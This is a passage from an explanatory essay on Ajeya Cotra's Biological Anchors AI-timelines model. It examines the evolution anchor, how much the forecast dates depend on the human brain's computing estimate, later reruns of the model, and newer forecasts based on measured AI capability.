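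In the evolution anchor, Cotra uses human brains only to check whether animals with large brains might dominate the total computation. Seven billion people at 1e15 FLOP/s perform 7e24 FLOP/s, slightly less than the nematodes' 1e25. For most of evolutionary history there were no people, while the number of tiny animals has probably stayed about the same. She concludes that the average ancestor was very small and uses the nematode to represent it.

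A higher estimate for the human brain would change the check but barely affect the result. At 1e17 FLOP/s per person, today's population would perform 70 times as much computation as the nematodes, but even a century at that rate would add only about 2e36 FLOP to a total of 1e41. The result would change more if Cotra had underestimated all large-brained animals in the same way, because fish, reptiles and mammals have existed for far longer than people.

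The human and nematode figures share one assumption about how much computation a synapse needs. Cotra budgets one to ten FLOP per second for each human synapse, and her nematode figure implies a similar rate. Both anchors would rise if synapses needed ten times as much computation, but only the lifetime anchor would rise if the human brain had ten times as many synapses as Carlsmith thought.

| Assumption | Human brain | Lifetime total | One nematode | Evolution total |
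|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's values | 1e15 FLOP/s | 1e24 FLOP | 1e4 FLOP/s | 1e41 FLOP |
| Ten times the FLOP per synapse | 1e16 FLOP/s | 1e25 FLOP | 1e5 FLOP/s | 1e42 FLOP |
| Ten times the human synapses | 1e16 FLOP/s | 1e25 FLOP | 1e4 FLOP/s | 1e41 FLOP |

Cotra thought that researchers could probably do better than evolution. Evolution does not limit population sizes to save computation, and an animal's survival depends partly on luck, which makes it a noisy test of intelligence. If evolution ran at 1e25 FLOP/s, Grok 4's entire training run equals 50 seconds of it. If developers needed as much computation as evolution did, a model trained with so little should be no more capable than the earliest animals with neurons.

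She nevertheless kept the median at 1e41, with a long tail of lower values. Her total might be too low in other ways, such as leaving out whatever came before true neurons. Lowering the median by several orders of magnitude would also have put it below the long-horizon neural network's 1e38, which seemed odd for an anchor that assumes less efficient training methods.

### Other estimates for evolution

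Ahuja and Schmidt collected criticisms of the 1e41 figure and added their own estimates in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*. One criticism, from forecasting researcher Nuño Sempere, is that Cotra counts the neurons but not the environment they respond to, which anyone rerunning evolution would also have to simulate. His examples of environments range from the video game Minecraft, which needs hardware capable of about 5e11 FLOP/s, to a simulation of the Earth as detailed as current atmospheric models.

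Ahuja and Schmidt calculated that running such simulations for a billion years would take 5e27 to 4e29 FLOP, a negligible addition to 1e41. But one copy of Minecraft could not hold 1e21 animals, and giving each animal its own copy would take about 5e48 FLOP. A shared world would take much less computation. Using as much computation for the environment as for the neurons would provide about 2e10 FLOP/s for every square metre of the Earth's surface, enough to run four copies of Minecraft for every 100 square metres. Nobody knows whether intelligence could evolve in a world that simple. A blogger writing as Meandering Moose proposed simulating living things and their surroundings atom by atom, and estimated that this would take 1e60 FLOP.

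Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, avoided counting animals by starting from the energy that reaches the Earth, about 4e24 joules a year. By Landauer's principle, this could erase at most about 1e47 bits a year at 3 degrees above absolute zero. Erdil then reduced the figure for several reasons:

- Each FLOP probably takes 100 to 1,000 bit erasures.
- Real systems use 10,000 to 100,000 times the minimum energy.
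- Evolution uses only 1/100 to 1/1,000 of the energy available.
- The Earth's surface is about 100 times hotter than 3 degrees above absolute zero, which raises the minimum energy 100-fold.

Together these leave about 1e36 FLOP a year, or 1e45 over a billion years. This is 10,000 times Cotra's figure, but Erdil meant it as an upper limit, and he didn't have to estimate how much a worm or a person computes. It doesn't answer Sempere's objection, because simulating a natural process on a computer can take more energy than the process itself.

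Selection may also bias the estimate, because people can only ask how hard it was for intelligence to evolve on a planet where it did, and the Earth may have been extremely lucky. Erdil estimated that correcting for this could raise the requirement by up to six orders of magnitude. But a correction may not be needed. Under a model by the economist Robin Hanson, if evolution had to get through several very unlikely steps, they would be spaced hundreds of millions of years apart. The abilities that set humans apart may have developed within the last 10 million years, which would be too fast for such a step.

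Ahuja and Schmidt kept Erdil's energy budget but replaced the physical limit with the efficiency of a human being. They divided the energy a person uses each second by the brain's FLOP/s to get the energy used per FLOP. They got an upper limit of 2e40 FLOP for evolution when they counted all the energy a person gets from food, and 6e40 when they counted only the brain's energy. These are upper limits because most sunlight never powers any nervous system, so the average joule reaching the Earth should produce less computation than a joule in a person. Their best guesses were lower, about 2e37 and 9e37.

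These limits are close to Cotra's 1e41 but support it only weakly. At the efficiency of a brain that performs 1e15 FLOP/s on 20 watts, a billion years of the Earth's energy budget would yield about 2e47 FLOP, more than a million times Ahuja and Schmidt's figure. Their limits must therefore also depend on large further reductions or on much lower inputs. They warn that converting energy into FLOP this way may be fundamentally flawed.

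Their method also gives the human brain a much larger role than it has in Cotra's calculation. In their spreadsheet, *Thermodynamic approaches to calculating the compute cost of evolution*, the energy used per FLOP depends directly on the brain's FLOP/s. Raising the brain figure tenfold cuts the energy per FLOP to a tenth and so raises their estimate for evolution tenfold, while Cotra's 1e41 would stay the same unless the nematode's figure rose too.

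## How much do the forecast dates depend on the brain figure?

A higher brain figure makes the forecast date later because it takes developers longer to afford the extra training compute. Cotra assumed that the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years, that spending on the largest training run would double every 2 years, and that better algorithms would halve the required compute every 2 to 3 years. These trends add about 0.12, 0.15 and 0.10 to 0.15 orders of magnitude a year, or about 0.4 in total, so the compute a project can afford, adjusted for better algorithms, grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year.

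### Changing only the brain figure

The following calculation applies Cotra's trends to a brain figure ten times higher or lower than 1e15 FLOP/s and keeps her other settings. Cotra did not do this calculation herself.

In the neural network anchors, training compute grows as F^1.8, so a tenfold change in the brain figure changes the requirement by 1.8 orders of magnitude. If available compute grows by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, that moves the date by four to five years. The genome and lifetime requirements change by one order of magnitude, which moves their dates by about two and a half years. The evolution anchor doesn't move if only the human figure changes, because its total comes from nematodes.

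The shifts grow once spending reaches a limit. Cotra expected the largest training run to cost about $1 billion in 2025. She capped spending at 1% of the GDP of the largest economy, which she assumed would grow 3% a year. If spending doubles every two years, it reaches the cap in the early 2040s. After that, spending growth adds about 0.01 orders of magnitude a year, and the combined rate falls from 0.4 to about 0.25 orders of magnitude a year. By then a project could afford roughly 1e34 FLOP in 2020 terms. The medium- and long-horizon medians are higher than this, so the slower rate applies to them and to the overall median of 2052.

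Growth since 2020 has been much faster than Cotra assumed. Astral Codex Ten, using Epoch AI's data, estimates it at a factor of 10.7 a year, or slightly more than one order of magnitude. The table shows how far the date moves at each growth rate.

| Change in the brain figure | Change in training compute | Before the spending cap | After the cap | At 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold, neural network anchors | 1.8 orders of magnitude | 4–5 years | 6–8 years | 2 years |
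| Tenfold, genome and lifetime anchors | 1 order | 2–3 years | 4 years | 1 year |
| Hundredfold, neural network anchors | 3.6 orders | 9–10 years | 13–15 years | 3.5 years |
| Hundredfold, genome and lifetime anchors | 2 orders | 5 years | 7–9 years | 2 years |
| Any, evolution anchor | None | None | None | None |

The overall median moves slightly less than the neural network anchors do. Its shift is an average of the anchors' shifts, weighted by how much probability each anchor has near the median. The medium- and long-horizon anchors have most of that probability, but the others have some. Making the brain figure ten times lower or higher would therefore move the median from 2052 to roughly 2046 or 2058.

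The low end of Carlsmith's range, 1e13 FLOP/s, would move the forecast date to about 2040, and the high end, 1e17 FLOP/s, would move it to about 2065. The shift to the earlier date is smaller because part of it falls before the cap, when affordable compute grows faster. The 2040 date may be too early, since 1e13 FLOP/s would lower the short-horizon median to about 3e27 FLOP, close to the amounts that Cotra gave less weight because they were already affordable.

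The late date could be even later, because Cotra also limited the total gain from better algorithms to between one and five orders of magnitude. Once algorithms stop improving, further progress depends only on cheaper chips and economic growth, and a tenfold change in the brain figure moves the neural network anchors' dates by 13 or 14 years. All these figures are approximate, because Cotra's spreadsheet lets the trends level off gradually instead of stopping at a fixed date.

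Cotra thought a median as early as 2040 or as late as 2080 was plausible. In 2022 she moved her median to 2040 and gave a 35% chance by 2036. Lowering the brain figure a hundredfold would shift the median by as much, but her change came partly from assuming smaller models and shorter horizons, not from a new estimate of the brain.

### Published reruns of the model

Published reruns have changed other inputs, or several at once. In 2022, Marius Hobbhahn, now at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, came closest to testing the brain figure. Cotra's median model uses ten times as much computation as the brain, while Hobbhahn's best guess was about a third as much as the brain. In the neural network anchors, switching to his guess has the same effect as lowering the brain figure 30-fold. At Cotra's growth rates, that would move the 2052 forecast about ten years earlier.

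Hobbhahn also assumed that algorithms would halve the required compute every 1.3 to 1.6 years and that prices would fall slightly more slowly than Cotra expected. He cut the genome anchor's weight from 10% to 1% and raised the lifetime anchor's from 5% to 10%. The resulting median was about 2036. More aggressive settings gave 2032, while his personal estimate, which allowed for disruptions outside the model, was 2041. The smaller model probably explains a good part of the difference from Cotra's forecast, but less than ten years, because each order of magnitude shifts the date less when algorithms improve faster. By the end of 2023, his own median was 2030 or earlier.

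Another rerun kept the training requirement the same and changed the trends. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* takes its figures for prices, spending and algorithms from a 2022 tournament for superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions. With these figures, Cotra's model gave about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070. The chance passes 50% in 2052 with her own settings, so the new trends delayed the median by at least 18 years, a longer delay than a hundredfold increase in the brain figure would cause. When the organisers asked the superforecasters directly, their median probability for 2070 was only 3.75%, so they evidently had other reasons for doubt as well.

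### Horizon length and algorithmic progress

Cotra considered every horizon length from one subjective second to several subjective years plausible. Moving from her medium-horizon median to her short-horizon one cuts training compute about 3,000-fold, which brings the date forward about as much as lowering the brain figure a hundredfold. At the growth rates that apply before spending reaches its cap, the full nine orders of magnitude in horizon length shift the date by 21 to 24 years. Carlsmith's full range for the brain figure, which becomes about seven orders of magnitude in training compute, shifts it by 17 to 19. On this measure, the brain figure matters nearly as much as horizon length, the input that worried Cotra most.

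Astral Codex Ten argues that the choice of anchors made little difference. The highest and lowest largely cancel out, and keeping only a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the forecast. This defends Cotra's average well, but the horizon still matters, because someone confident in short horizons would have reached a much earlier date. That view was reasonable to consider in 2020, since Cotra thought short-horizon models could probably automate more than 5% of the work people do, including customer service calls and routine coding.

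An error in the assumed rate of algorithmic progress grows every year, while an error in the brain figure changes the compute requirement only once. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, their efficiency grows about 0.35 orders of magnitude a year faster than Cotra assumed. After ten years, the difference is about 3.5 orders of magnitude, as much as the neural network anchors' compute requirements would fall if the brain figure were lowered to 1e13.

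Cotra said she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* notes that she put most of her effort into the 2020 training requirement and relatively little into the three trends. Her main source on algorithms was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, who measured how much compute successive image classifiers needed to match the 2012 classifier AlexNet. The amount fell 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months.

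She lengthened this to two to three years because researchers could work directly on a narrow benchmark, while nobody could yet measure progress on a transformative model. Later research supported shortening it instead. Measured progress varies about tenfold between tasks and is faster on hard tasks, where more improvements remain to be found. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites three estimates for language models, from Epoch AI, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and Gundlach and colleagues. These estimates imply halving times of six to eight months.

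### Was algorithmic progress the main error?

Astral Codex Ten's 2022 article *Biological Anchors* included the defence that the model wasn't very sensitive to algorithmic progress. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 review concluded the opposite, and found that Cotra's estimates had been close for spending and prices but far too low for algorithmic progress.

The review takes its comparison from John Crox, who in 2025 checked Tom Davidson's model, a successor to Bio Anchors. Davidson's model sets the training requirement much as Cotra's does, but also allows for AI speeding up AI research. Some of the review's figures don't match Crox's. The review says Cotra and Davidson expected AI to improve by a factor of 3.6 a year, but Crox gives about 2.5 for Davidson's model, and Cotra's trends imply 2.3 to 2.6. The review also gives 3.6 as the measured yearly growth in compute before any gain from algorithms,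 so it may have repeated the number by mistake.

With the lower figure, the gap between expected and measured growth is wider, and algorithms explain only a little more than half of it. The rest comes from raw compute, which grew by a factor of about 3.6 a year, while Cotra's trends for prices and spending after 2025 imply a factor of about 1.9. But she expected spending to rise rapidly before 2025. At her forecast price, a billion dollars would have bought about 4e26 FLOP in 2025, close to the 5e26 that xAI used for Grok 4. Her compute forecast for 2025 was good, and her larger error was in algorithmic progress. Correcting that error alone would still leave a substantial gap if compute keeps growing at the measured rate.

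The review also says that Davidson's model gives 2030 with Epoch AI's growth figures. But according to Crox, those figures alone moved the date for automating the whole economy from about 2040 to late 2034. Crox also lowered the training requirement from 1e36 to 2e32 FLOP. Crox derived the lower figure from a judgement that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and from Davidson's estimate of how much more compute full automation would take. The two changes together gave late 2028, and allowing for slower growth in compute and algorithms brought Crox's average to 2030.

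Crox's lower requirement provides a rough check on the sensitivity calculation. It is a cut of 3.7 orders of magnitude, about as much as the neural network anchors would fall if the brain figure dropped from 1e15 to 1e13. With Davidson's original growth rates, the cut made the date eight years earlier, moving it from 2040 to 2032. Cotra's trends before the spending cap would make it nine or ten years earlier. The small difference makes sense because AI speeds up its own development in Davidson's model.

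With Epoch AI's growth rates, the same cut moved the forecast date about six years earlier, from late 2034 to late 2028. Steady growth of about 12 times a year would give a shift of three and a half years. The brain figure may matter more than the last column of the table suggests, because fast growth may not last long enough. Crox expected that after about 2030 each leading company would have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres to keep up the pace.

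If growth did continue at 10.7 times a year, the dates would be much earlier and closer together. The largest training runs of 2020 used about 1e23 FLOP, and Cotra's medium-horizon median is 3e34. Growing by those 11.5 orders of magnitude would take about 11 years, which puts the date at 2031. A brain figure of 1e14 would move the date to 2029, and 1e16 would move it to 2033.

### Does the brain constrain the date at all?

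Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, thinks that no estimate of the brain's computing power, high or low, can be used to predict when AI will arrive. His 2021 dialogue *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* begins with Hans Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*, in which Moravec used trends in computing power to project strong AI for around 2010. Computers did become much more powerful, but strong AI didn't arrive. Yudkowsky argues that even a correct estimate of the brain's computing power would not have made the forecast reliable, because nobody knew what a given amount of computing power would produce.

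He made the same objection to Cotra, arguing that brains and computers use computation in different ways and that the first successful AI might not have the features her model measures. If developers built such an AI by 2040, he expected them to use a method that nobody yet knew. He mostly expected the design behind GPT-3 to stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level, even at the size Cotra calculated for a human-like model. He also noted that AI forecasters tend to predict success about 30 years ahead, as Cotra's median did.

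Holden Karnofsky, then chief executive of Open Philanthropy, accepts much of this. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he writes that Cotra's method "acts as if" developers will build transformative AI by brute-force trial and error, and that they almost certainly won't. But he argues that by the time brute force becomes affordable, someone may well have used it or found something cheaper. He therefore treats the forecast as a rough limit on how late transformative AI is likely to arrive. He put the chance of its arrival at 10% or more by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two in three by 2100.

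In a separate reply, Karnofsky argued that Moravec's record is better than it looks. He said most people in 1988 would have dismissed the idea of strong AI, so someone who expects it within a few decades of 2010 should find Moravec's forecast impressive. Karnofsky also disputed the 30-year pattern, because his own median was about 40 years away and he knew people who had used Cotra's report to reach medians of 15 years or less.

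The brain figure still matters if the forecast is treated as an upper limit on when transformative AI will arrive. If the figure is too high, the limit is later than necessary but still holds, whereas if it is too low, the limit could be too early. At 1e17 FLOP/s, for example, the overall median would fall around 2065, and Karnofsky would have less reason to be surprised if transformative AI had not arrived by 2060.

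Astral Codex Ten finds that progress since 2020 has come largely from more compute and measurable gains in efficiency, as Cotra expected, and not from the kind of new method Yudkowsky had in mind. But Yudkowsky was right to expect earlier dates than Cotra's. Karnofsky also used the anchors to argue against early dates, saying he would have little sympathy for a probability of transformative AI above 50% by 2036. That argument relied partly on Cotra's projection that affordable compute would grow slowly, and it has held up much worse than his argument about late dates.

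### What forecasters use now

Several recent forecasts start from what AI systems can already do. The AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario, originally built its model on time horizons measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR's time horizon is the length of the tasks an AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person. Cotra's horizon length is different because it refers to the wait for feedback during training. A model trained with frequent feedback may still complete long tasks.

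The AI Futures Project chose a time horizon that would be long enough for an automated coder, which it defines as AI so useful for coding that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it. The model then extrapolates METR's time-horizon trend to estimate how much effective compute, meaning compute adjusted for better algorithms, would produce that horizon. The date still depends on compute, but the compute requirement is based on measured AI performance instead of the brain. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the median automated-coder date of one of its forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

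This method also has an uncertain starting point. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. People also disagree about how quickly horizons will lengthen as compute grows, which can change the dates a great deal. The group therefore added two other measures, AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up their software engineers. They prefer the second, and extrapolate how long the speed-up takes to double.

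By November 2026, their forecasts were much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Once one exists, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They made these forecasts by extrapolating the quality of AI's research judgement, the speed-up that staff report and the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated. None of these methods uses an estimate of the brain's computing power.

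The main evidence for the 2027 forecast was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with AI causing roughly 80% of the increase. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, so the forecast depends heavily on an uncertain estimate. If affordable compute, adjusted for better algorithms, grew by two orders of magnitude a year, twice the measured rate, a tenfold error in the brain figure would move Cotra's neural network anchors by less than a year.
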